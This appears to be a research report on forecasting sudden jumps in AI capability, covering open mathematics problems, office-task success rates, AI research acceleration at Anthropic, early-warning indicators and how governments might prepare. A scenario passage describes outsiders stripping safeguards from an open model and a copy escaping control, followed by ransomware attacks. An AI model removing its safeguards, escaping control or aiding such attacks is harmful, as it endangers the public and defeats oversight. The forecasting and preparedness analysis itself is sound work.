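Benchmark scores gave some warning. FrontierMath results in 2026 showed that AI was improving at mathematics much faster than expected. But the benchmark's questions all have known answers, so the results couldn't show how close AI was to solving open problems. By the October release, the benchmark was also too easy to tell the best models apart.

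A graded set of unsolved problems is a better tool. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes such a set, with solutions that a computer can check. Mathematicians estimated how long an expert would need for each problem, from one to four weeks for the shortest to three to ten years for the longest. If AI solves the shorter problems first, that gives some warning before it solves the harder ones. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI had already made significant contributions on its own by July 2026, about three months before the October release. Three months is enough time for a university to change its plans for new doctoral students, but not to retrain its staff.

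#### A jump in ability or a threshold?

The number of solved problems can jump even when ability rises steadily. Suppose an earlier model could have solved four of OpenAI's 4,000 problems and success follows the kind of S-curve that Epoch AI uses. Going from four solved problems to 372 then takes the same gain in ability as going from 372 to about 3,650. The first gain multiplies the number of solutions by 93, and the second by only about ten.

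Mathematicians had also built up a huge backlog of open problems over centuries, and a model that can solve a certain kind of problem can work through all the problems of that kind at once. The attempts were cheap. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI as saying the solutions to its ten August problems would cost roughly $2,000 at its usual prices. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the October results cost $100 to $1,000 each. If failed attempts cost the same, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The zeta function result was an exception and probably took far more computing.

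A backlog also runs out. Only 68 of djbinder's 100 problems remain, so the recent pace could last little more than a year even if the rest were no harder. The count of new solutions must then fall, but that won't mean AI has stopped improving.

The order of events also fits a threshold. AI settled obscure questions first, then a well-known conjecture, then hundreds of problems and finally the most famous one. A sudden new method could have produced the same order, but it would more likely have solved easy and hard problems together. GPT-6 Astra was also only about four months ahead of the long-run trend on Epoch AI's general index when OpenAI released it, far less than a lead of 34 years.

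But steady progress is only part of the explanation. The steep rise in FrontierMath scores suggests that mathematical ability itself was growing unusually quickly. Most likely, a period of fast improvement carried AI past the level needed to solve many open problems. The data don't show how much the fast improvement and the threshold each contributed.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 21%. These figures contradict some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be done by brute-force search.

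The October papers covered most of the broad areas of mathematics, and a second company proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the effects outside mathematics are so far small. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expects some once people understand the new ideas. The jump therefore looks revolutionary if planners measure it by famous problems solved, but it has not yet shown up in new products.

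### Office work

The best evidence for gradual progress comes from office work. Mertens and colleagues set out to distinguish two patterns. In a "crashing wave", AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, and soon afterwards does the same on longer ones. In a "rising tide", it improves modestly on short and long tasks at the same time.

The study started from the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out those where AI might save at least a tenth of a worker's time, and GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would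 accept the answer without edits. The July 2026 version has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

Sixty per cent of the answers reached that standard. About half matched an average worker, and 27% were better than that. Length made surprisingly little difference. If *p* is the chance of success, the fitted curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. The curve gives a success rate of about 68% on a 10-minute task, 62% on a 100-minute task and 55% on a 1,000-minute (nearly 17-hour) task. Around the average, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points.

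Progress over time was just as even. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to 70% on tasks of about an hour and a half. Success rates rose by eight to ten percentage points a year for tasks of every length, and most groups of occupations gained by similar amounts. If that continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97% by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. That bound may be too low, because their data end before the fast progress of 2026.

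#### METR's steeper curve

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data and got a slope of 1.08 instead of 0.27. The difference may be even larger for a single model. A slope of 1.08 would make a model's 80% time horizon about 19 times shorter than its 50% horizon, but METR found that it was only four to six times shorter, which implies a slope of around two. The table shows what each slope means for a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

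| Task length | Office study (slope 0.27) | METR's data, refitted (1.08) | Implied by METR's time horizons (about 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% | 17% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% | 3% |

These slopes also determine how abruptly AI would become able to do a worker's task. In the office study, the best models' log-odds of success rose by about 0.41 a year. At that pace, they would take nearly 11 years to go from 10% to 90% success on a task. On the steepest METR curve, with time horizons growing as fast as they did in 2025 and 2026, this would take between two and three years. Even METR's "wave" would therefore take years, although two years is a short time for someone who has to learn a new trade.

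Comparing doubling times can mislead when the curve is this flat. The length of office task that AI completes at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figure for software, yet success on tasks of any particular length rose slowly. When length barely affects success, a small gain in success corresponds to an enormous gain in length. Mertens and colleagues sensibly recommend tracking success rates instead.

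#### Does the flat curve rule out jumps?

Measurement error could make a steep curve look flat. Mertens and colleagues tested one possible source, workers misjudging how long tasks take. The workers' estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5, in either direction, to flatten METR's slope to the one Mertens and colleagues found. That error seems too large for misjudged times to be the whole explanation.

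The test doesn't cover errors in the ratings. Mertens and colleagues think noise in the ratings is unlikely to matter much, but random mistakes in a yes-or-no verdict flatten this kind of curve, because they pull every success rate towards 50%. Workers would have to get about a third of their verdicts wrong to make a slope of 1.08 look like 0.27 at the observed average. That is a high error rate, but they were guessing what a hypothetical manager would accept, and nobody used the answers for real work. Smaller errors in both lengths and ratings could together account for a good part of the gap.

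The difference from METR's results is more likely due to the study's format than to the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so if the kind of work were the reason, the study's computing tasks should have had a much steeper slope than its other tasks. Their slope was 0.29, almost the same as the average. Every task in the study, however long it would take a person, came with all the necessary information and needed only a short written answer, so a model could hardly make an early mistake and then build on it for hours, as an agent can in a long chain of steps.

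Averages could also hide jumps in single tasks. If AI suddenly learned to do each of 1,000 tasks on some random day within ten years, the average success rate would rise smoothly by ten percentage points a year, close to what Mertens and colleagues observed, yet every affected worker would experience a jump. Their data can't rule this out, because only five of the 41 models answered each example, too few to follow a task from one generation of models to the next.

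The study gives good reason to doubt that AI will take over office tasks in order of length, because length alone explained almost none of the variation in the ratings. A government that expected AI to take over one-hour tasks this year and ten-hour tasks next year would be preparing for the wrong order. But AI could still make sudden jumps that depend on another feature of the tasks, such as whether they require judgment about people.

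### What the domains that jumped have in common

In mathematics and cybersecurity, answers are easy to check. A program can verify a formal proof, and a test can show whether an attack on a simulated system worked. Developers can use such checks to train models, as they did with reasoning models, and users can discard failures with almost no effort. OpenAI's model produced publishable results on only about 9% of the problems it tried, which was enough for one of the largest releases in the history of mathematics. An assistant that wrote 9% of a company's letters correctly would be useless, because somebody would have to read them all.

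Cybersecurity and mathematics also had a backlog. Old software is full of undiscovered flaws, just as mathematics was full of open problems, and a better model can start on all of them at once. The monthly number of recorded flaws and the number of solved conjectures are poor measures of ability because both rise when someone pays for a large search. Most office work arrives day by day, so there is less of a backlog to work through. If a model could suddenly write perfect minutes, there would be little reason to run it on last year's meetings.

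Partial success is also more useful in office work than in the other two domains. A nearly complete proof leaves the problem open, and an attack that stops at step 28 of 32 doesn't take over the network, but a draft that needs edits still saves a worker time. Mertens and colleagues scored such drafts 4 to 6 and counted them as failures, so AI's usefulness at work probably rose even more gradually than the success rates they reported.

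The contrast within cybersecurity supports the same conclusion. There was a clear jump in exploiting flaws, where a computer can check whether an attempt worked. The evidence was mixed for finding flaws, where people often have to decide whether a report describes a real and serious problem. Part of this difference may come from measurement, because there was no good benchmark for finding flaws. Still, it suggests that forecasters should look at kinds of task rather than whole professions. Accountants, for example, reconcile ledgers and advise clients. AI could improve suddenly at reconciling ledgers, which software can check, but only slowly at advising clients, which it can't.

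Three domains are too few to prove any of this, and the comparison has a serious weakness in its timing. The newest model in the office study came out in August 2025, eight months before Mythos Preview and more than a year before the October papers. Someone comparing all three fields that August would have found no jump of this kind in any of them. A fair test would give the same office tasks to the models of late 2026 and track each task separately. If scores have jumped on tasks that a computer can check but risen by the usual eight to ten points a year on the rest, ease of checking is probably what matters. If scores have jumped on all the tasks, the rising tide pattern described only 2024 and 2025.

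## Early signs of a jump towards radically transformative AI

The jumps in mathematics and cybersecurity have so far had few effects outside those fields. A jump towards radically transformative AI would be much broader, so a leading indicator for it must track more than progress on one kind of test.

A good indicator changes early enough before the event for people to act, and it seldom changes when no event follows. The people who need the warning must be able to observe the indicator. It should also move gradually, because an indicator that jumps at the same moment as the event gives no warning.

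Nobody can measure the false-alarm rate directly, because no jump of this size in AI has happened yet. The best substitute is to look for times when an indicator moved but no jump followed. For example, the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in 2024, and the usual explanation is reasoning models rather than AI taking over research. A doubling of pace is therefore not enough by itself to signal a jump.

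### The speed of AI research

AI research is the most promising place to look for early signs of a jump, because AI that speeds up its own development could improve many abilities at once. Sarma and colleagues consider such acceleration the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and think AI companies are best placed to track it.

For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a 1.3-fold or threefold speedup. They also guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

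The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would inflate its ratio, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

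A further doubling is more striking because the baseline starts in March 2024 and so already includes most of the faster progress that followed the 2024 break. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the doubling. This removes one common innocent explanation, but METR thinks other factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025.

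Outsiders can't check the most important step, which is estimating the share due to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's public reporting gave a weaker signal. In August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government that relied on the public version would have learned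 of this possibility in November, almost four months later.

#### How forecasters responded

The estimate changed some forecasts a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. One way to get this figure is to take 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Only a year earlier, the project's model of the research feedback loop had seemed to point to slower progress. Less than three months before the update, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November at under 4%.

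All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their separate methods show how much warning the indicator might give:

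- Keeping only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speedup gives a median date of February 2027.
- Extending the recent growth in research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.

The warning time is therefore between three months and a little over a year and a half. The methods also rely on much of the same evidence, so their rough agreement on 2027 is weaker support for that date than it appears.

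The 1.7 figure is sensitive to the choice of data. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as in METR's analysis of all developers, the same 80% share leaves a speedup from AI of about 1.3. That would be only slightly surprising, because it is the top of the range that Greenblatt had expected for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Other readers of METR's chart saw a jump as well as a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores with a step up at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This fits the points well and lies within METR's interval. The step matters for the forecast because a one-off gain contributes nothing to later progress. In spring, Todd had argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a feedback loop was unlikely and that a bigger model was a more plausible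 explanation, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. That was reasonable for Mythos, but it can't explain the later models as easily.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought finds strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence (Davidson, 2026). The faster pace at Anthropic counts against the extreme view that extra research labour is almost useless without extra chips. It doesn't test the view that a shortage of chips would cap progress at several times today's pace, because Anthropic is nowhere near that cap. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

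Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. This seems a better reading of the evidence than AI Futures Project's. One company's acceleration over one year, measured on increasingly easy benchmarks, justifies earlier forecasts but not a date precise to within months.

#### What researchers say about their own productivity

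Staff surveys take much less work than an eleven-week investigation and could give earlier warning. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. By autumn, the informal estimate was about twelve times, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Converting that figure into a speed of progress is hard. Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling. Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and growth in training compute did not speed up, so she infers that software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times.

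In July, METR (2026) guessed that overall progress would be twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's calculation in April implied that they would need to be about 40 times as productive. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a twelvefold gain in productivity makes progress about 4 times as fast on METR's guess, 2.1 times on Cotra's estimate and 1.6 times on Anthropic's. Staff reports would have been compatible with almost any estimate, although Cotra finds it encouraging that they match hers.

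The reported gains may also be too high. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI tools made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. They estimated that this multiplier was 1.3 in March 2025 and forecast that it would be 2.5 in March 2027, which is steady growth and no sign of a jump. METR (2026) had also judged in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

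Controlled trials should be more reliable, but AI has become too useful for them to work well. In one METR trial, developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the trial showed, and that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

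### A test of research judgement

Research involves deciding which experiments are worth running, as well as running them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separately tests the ability to choose experiments.

The model under test designs experiments but writes no code. A second model, the same in every run, carries out each experiment and reports the results. The first model interprets them and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one high-end GPU or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

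The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needs 10, the multiplier is two. Very weak models can't be compared with an expert directly, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with GPT-4 and convert the result to the human scale.

Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that December, it has doubled every three months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it probably beat the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

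The break falls within two months of the start of METR's faster period, and the two studies use quite different data. But a second score in *TasteVal* shows no break, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. This score compares only a model's final result with the expert's, regardless of how much computing the model used.

Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest. A model that takes 40 hours to reach the same 90% has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. A model that matches the expert's final score in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. An 11% higher score therefore quadruples the multiplier, so steady progress could look like a sudden acceleration as models approach expert level.

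That would still leave the break meaningful. If computing power limits research, a model that needs a quarter as much is far more useful, however small the gain in its final score. But it does mean that the three-month doubling time may not last. Only about three doublings have happened since the break, and the tasks give quick, clear feedback that much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into the AI Futures Project's model anyway, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

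Outsiders can run the test on any model they can use, which gives it a great advantage over METR's investigation as an indicator. But it can't cover models that companies keep private, and it confirmed the break only about ten months after it happened.

### Signs inside models

Some methods can reveal progress on a skill before ordinary test scores change. The simplest is to have a model attempt the same task many times. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts will almost always score zero on an ordinary test, but an evaluator who runs 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

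The extra warning can be large. Suppose the success rate follows the usual S-curve and rises as fast as scores on FrontierMath did in 2026. It would then take about 18 months to rise from 0.1% to 50%. An evaluator who makes only six attempts has an even chance of seeing a success once the rate reaches 11%, five to six months before it reaches 50%. The method needs a quick and easy way to recognise a success, so it suits mathematics and software better than legal advice. On slowly improving office tasks, the warning would come too many years ahead to be of much use.

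According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast the model's success rate on part of a programming test before training was complete. It extrapolated from smaller models, some trained with a thousandth of the computing power, using the average logarithm of the success rate. On that scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. The forecast was accurate, but it left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would have shown most clearly.

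The fine-tuning method described earlier could give up to 14 months of warning. In published tests, it predicted the results of larger models that already existed. This is useful evidence, but weaker than a correct forecast about a model nobody had trained yet.

Researchers can also look for the mechanism behind a skill. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later, it suddenly began to get new ones right. They worked out the method the network had learned and measured how much of it was present at each stage of training. The method had been building up gradually long before the scores jumped.

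They could construct this measure only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network. For a skill that no model has yet, nobody knows which mechanism to look for. Internal measures have therefore been much more useful for explaining jumps than for predicting them, and they are the least useful of these methods for planners today.

#### Does recovery slow down before a jump?

Ecologists have a warning sign that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. As a lake or a forest nears a tipping point, it tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances. In a simple model, the system's distance from its normal state is

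*x*ₜ₊₁ = *ρx*ₜ + shock

Here *ρ* is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. Fluctuations grow as *ρ* nears one, because their variance is proportional to 1/(1 − *ρ*²). If *ρ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples.

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). They gradually added predatory fish until the food web changed, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

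The idea doesn't apply well to AI progress. It requires a stable state that the system returns to, and AI capability has none. In the random walk that best described technology costs, every shock is permanent, so *ρ* is always one and there is no recovery to slow down. The method also needs frequent measurements, but Epoch AI's index had only 17 record scores in four years. Finally, a new training method is an outside disturbance, which can tip even a system that shows no sign of weakening.

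A widening spread of results across training runs might be a related sign that models are close to acquiring a skill. In the experiments with small models described earlier, chance determined which training runs near the critical size succeeded and which failed. A developer could look for this spread by training several small models on the same skill. That would require many extra training runs, so it is practical only for small models.

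### Milestones and lists

Another approach is to identify in advance the events that would show a broader jump is approaching. *Artificial Canaries* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, 2021) calls these events canaries, after the birds that miners once took underground to detect bad air. Experts map the abilities that a transformative system would need, much as in judgmental distillation mapping. The best canaries are milestones with many outgoing arrows on this map, because progress on them would open the way to many other abilities.

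This rule is a good reason not to choose a canary for its fame. Solving a famous mathematical problem has few arrows leading out of it, while an ability to learn from experience would have many. The method's weakness is that the experts who draw the arrows could be wrong about what depends on what.

Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for rethinking a plan that assumes slow progress. One is AI completing several-week software projects without help, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first may come soon, since the best models already complete tasks that take people about a working week, and at the recent pace they would reach two weeks around March 2027. The second is closer to what planners want to know, but "substantially automated" needs a stricter definition before companies' figures can be compared.

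The most detailed public list of early signs is in Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025. It describes the slowest and fastest plausible paths to AI that can replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and derives signs that would distinguish them. Newman considers the speedup of AI research the most important sign but doubts that outsiders could see it, so he chooses signs that the public could observe. On the fast path, most of these should appear by the end of 2026.

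| Newman's sign of a fast path | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman scores on very hard tests such as FrontierMath | Scores of 94% by September |
| Rapid growth in spending on data centres | Computing capacity doubling every seven months |
| Agents that do long tasks in real work | Partial: OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours |
| Reasoning gains that extend to tasks without clear answers | Weak: models still do worse on work that calls for judgment |
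| Adoption well beyond early users | Wide use, but little effect yet on output or employment |
| A major new technique every year, such as one for continuous learning | Unclear, because companies keep their methods secret |

Most of the clear successes are on tasks that a computer can check, which is also consistent with Newman's slow path. But on that path AI only doubled the speed of human researchers, and Anthropic's staff now report gains several times larger. The public signs therefore suggest a fairly slow path, while the internal ones suggest a fast path. Newman anticipated this difference, noting that adoption in the wider economy could lag without slowing AI development.

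### Unused computing power and hidden models

Outsiders can measure only part of the overhang of computing power that would make a jump larger. They can follow chip sales and data centre construction, but they can't easily see the figure they need, which is how much of that capacity a company could switch to a new method. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, according to Bot Mutiny.

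Money can also be an unused resource. If Claude Opus 5.5 designs experiments for a thirtieth of what an expert costs, a company could spend 30 times as much on AI for each problem before it cost more than an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn think this extra spending could improve results substantially. An evaluation with a low budget might therefore miss a jump in capabilities that a company could achieve the next day by spending more.

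Outsiders who look only at public models may also mistake a lasting acceleration for a one-off jump until the next releases. Mowshowitz says one could argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single step and that progress then continued at the old rate, but that this no longer fits the data once Anthropic's internal models are included.

A sudden stop in publishing on a topic can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly took this as a sign of secret work on a bomb. But AI companies also withhold models and methods to protect their profits or, as with Mythos Preview, to prevent misuse. Secrecy would be a clearer sign if several companies stopped publishing on the same narrow topic at about the same time.

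### Which signs deserve most attention

The table ranks the main indicators by how useful they would be to a government, assuming that it can get access to company data.

| Indicator | Likely warning | Main cause of false alarms | Who can observe it | Could it jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of research inside AI companies | Months to under two years | Faster progress with other causes | Staff and invited auditors | Yes, as AI takes over the last human tasks |
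| Rare successes over many attempts at research tasks | Over a year for fast-improving skills | Tasks that are simpler than real research | Anyone with the model and a large budget | Only if a new method appears |
| Tests of research judgement | Probably months | Small gains that look large near expert level | Outside testers, after release | Yes, as in December 2025 |
| Unused computing power | Years, but no date | Large stocks that nobody finds a use for | Partly public | Seldom |
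| Public milestones and adoption | Little | Famous results with few consequences | Everyone | Often |
| Mechanisms inside models | None shown for large models | Unknown | Mainly developers | Less than test scores |

Research speed is the most useful early sign because it measures the process that could cause the jump. Without access to company data, it is much less useful, and the best option is to test whether models ever succeed over repeated attempts at a task. These should be research tasks, since a rare success at writing poems would not be evidence that AI can speed up its own development.

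Two indicators are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a broad jump is coming, and each indicator always detects a coming jump but also gives a false alarm 20% of the time when none is coming. After one alarm, the chance of a jump is about 36%. If both indicators give an alarm and their errors are independent, it is about 74%. The errors of METR's estimate and *TasteVal* are only partly independent, because both mostly cover tasks with clear answers.

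Some narrow jumps would be evidence of a broader jump because they remove a limit on AI research. The clearest example is a jump in how well AI chooses experiments, and the next clearest is a jump in how well it notices and fixes mistakes during long projects. A way for models to keep learning from their own work would also be evidence, since it would help in almost every field.

Simultaneous jumps in several fields would also be evidence of a jump towards radically transformative AI, even if those fields were unrelated to AI research. If ten fields each had an independent 10% chance of jumping in a given year, four or more would jump in the same year only about 1% of the time, so such a cluster would suggest a common cause. If the fields were ones where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, the cause might just be a better way of training on those checks.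 A cluster that included legal advice, management and scientific judgement would be much stronger evidence, because a training method of that kind could not easily explain it.

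## Preparing when the timing and place of a jump are unknown

Suppose a health ministry can replace vulnerable hospital software for $1 billion, and a dangerous AI would cost it $20 billion if the old software were still in use. The ministry is deciding whether to have the new software ready for a particular two-year period. When that period begins, the dangerous ability will be five years of ordinary progress away, as in the earlier comparison of forecasting models.

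The ministry breaks even on the new software if the chance of AI covering that distance in two years is 5%. Under the smooth model the chance is 0.1%, so going without the software has an expected loss of $0.02 billion, and the ministry should not buy it. Under the jump model the chance is 17% and the expected loss is $3.4 billion, more than three times the price of the software, so the ministry should buy it. The recommendations differ even though both forecasters expect the same average progress.

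The ministry only needs to know whether jumps come more often than about once every 36 years, the rate at which the chance reaches 5% with the jump model's other settings unchanged. Reasonable people can still disagree about that. After eight years without a jump, the two priors considered earlier gave a 13% and a 3% chance of a jump in the next two years.

### Preparation time and warnings

Replacing the software takes two years, so if the ministry orders it today, the hospitals are protected only from the third year on. If the danger is five years' worth of progress away today, the order can't remove the 17% risk in the first two years. Waiting a year to order would also leave the hospitals exposed during the third year, when the chance of AI crossing the threshold is about 18% in the smooth model and 9% in the jump model. Both figures are above 5%, so both forecasters would order now.

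They disagree about how much it is worth paying to finish sooner. The smooth model puts the expected loss during a two-year wait at only $0.02 billion, so there is no reason to hurry. The jump model gives a good reason:

| Preparation time | Chance of being caught unprepared | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17% | $3.4 billion |
| 1 year | 5% | $1 billion |
| 6 months | 0.5% | $0.1 billion |

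On these figures, the ministry could pay up to $2.4 billion extra to finish in one year instead of two. The risk falls so steeply because each jump adds four years of progress and the threshold is five years away, so a fast builder usually has some time left after a jump. If each jump added six years, a single one would reach the threshold, and even a six-month preparation time would leave a risk of about 5%.

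A warning can replace early spending if it leaves enough time to prepare. With a perfect warning, the ministry would buy the software only when it was needed, at an average cost of $0.17 billion. Real indicators are less reliable. Suppose one catches 80% of crossings and gives a false alarm in 20% of quiet periods. The ministry would then buy the software 30% of the time and be unprepared for a crossing 3.4% of the time, for an average cost of $0.98 billion, only slightly less than the $1 billion it would spend by buying at the start.

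Missed crossings account for most of the average cost, because each one costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. Reducing false alarms from 20% to 5% would lower the average cost only to $0.86 billion, while catching 95% of crossings instead of 80% would lower it to about $0.5 billion. An agency that plans to wait for a warning should therefore choose a sensitive indicator and accept that it will sometimes act on a false alarm.

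### Planning without agreed probabilities

Planners speak of deep uncertainty when experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for actions that do reasonably well across many plausible futures. The table shows what three plans would cost the ministry in three possible futures, in billions of dollars.

| Plan | No danger | Danger with a year's warning | Danger without warning |
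|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a warning | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Do the slow parts now | 0.3 | 1 | 20.3 |
| Build everything now | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A planner can compare plans by regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the future that happens. The worst regret is 19 for waiting, 19.3 for doing the slow parts and 1 for building everything. A planner who wants to minimize the worst regret would therefore build everything now, and doesn't have to estimate how likely each future is.

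This rule's weakness is that its answer depends on which futures someone includes in the table. Adding a sufficiently terrible one can justify almost any expense, a criticism Sarma and colleagues also make of arguments for preparing early. The rule also considers only one domain at a time. A government with ten domains to protect may be unable to afford $10 billion to prepare them all fully, but it might find $3 billion to do the slow parts in all ten and leave only work it can finish within a year. The slow parts could include signing contracts, training staff and testing replacement software. This approach keeps the government's options open, but it fails when a jump comes without warning.

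Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts that show what a decision would change. A minister choosing between two plans needs a forecast of the damage under each, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help with that choice.

Scenario exercises can uncover problems that a table of costs leaves out. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios for testing policies, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes progress fast and whether one dominant actor or many develop advanced AI. In one ending of the slowest scenario, a company's last big training run unexpectedly succeeds in 2027, and policymakers dismiss it as an isolated case. Four months later, another company releases an open model of similar ability. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and ransomware overwhelms shops, logistics networks and local governments.

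A town council could use that story to ask who would restore its payroll system if every security company were already busy. The scenario assumes that AI progress has levelled off by late 2026, which has not happened. The ending is still a useful test because it depends only on one unexpected success and a copy that escapes control. But AI scenarios age quickly, and an agency that rehearses only old ones may prepare for an outdated pace of change.

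### Measures that help in any domain

Not knowing where a jump will come makes general measures more attractive. Suppose there are ten domains, each with a 3% chance of a dangerous jump in the next two years and a possible loss of $20 billion. A separate $1 billion protection isn't worth building in any of them, since the expected loss in each is only $600 million. Yet the expected loss across all ten is $6 billion. A general measure that costs $2 billion and prevents half the damage, wherever it occurs, would prevent $3 billion in losses on average.

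Incident response is a good example. A team that can isolate infected computers and restore them from backups is useful whether or not the attacker used AI, and whether the target is a hospital or a bank. The capacity to write and install software patches is another. Governments also need people who can test new models. IFP, an American think tank, recommends giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Two years of that funding would cost about a sixth as much as the hospital software in the example.

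Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for this kind of resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They would rather strengthen defences and recovery than restrict access to powerful models. Such restrictions can fail as soon as one capable model becomes available outside them, and they concentrate power in the few organisations that keep access. Sarma and colleagues cite them for the related point that real-world obstacles help determine whether a new ability gives attackers an advantage.

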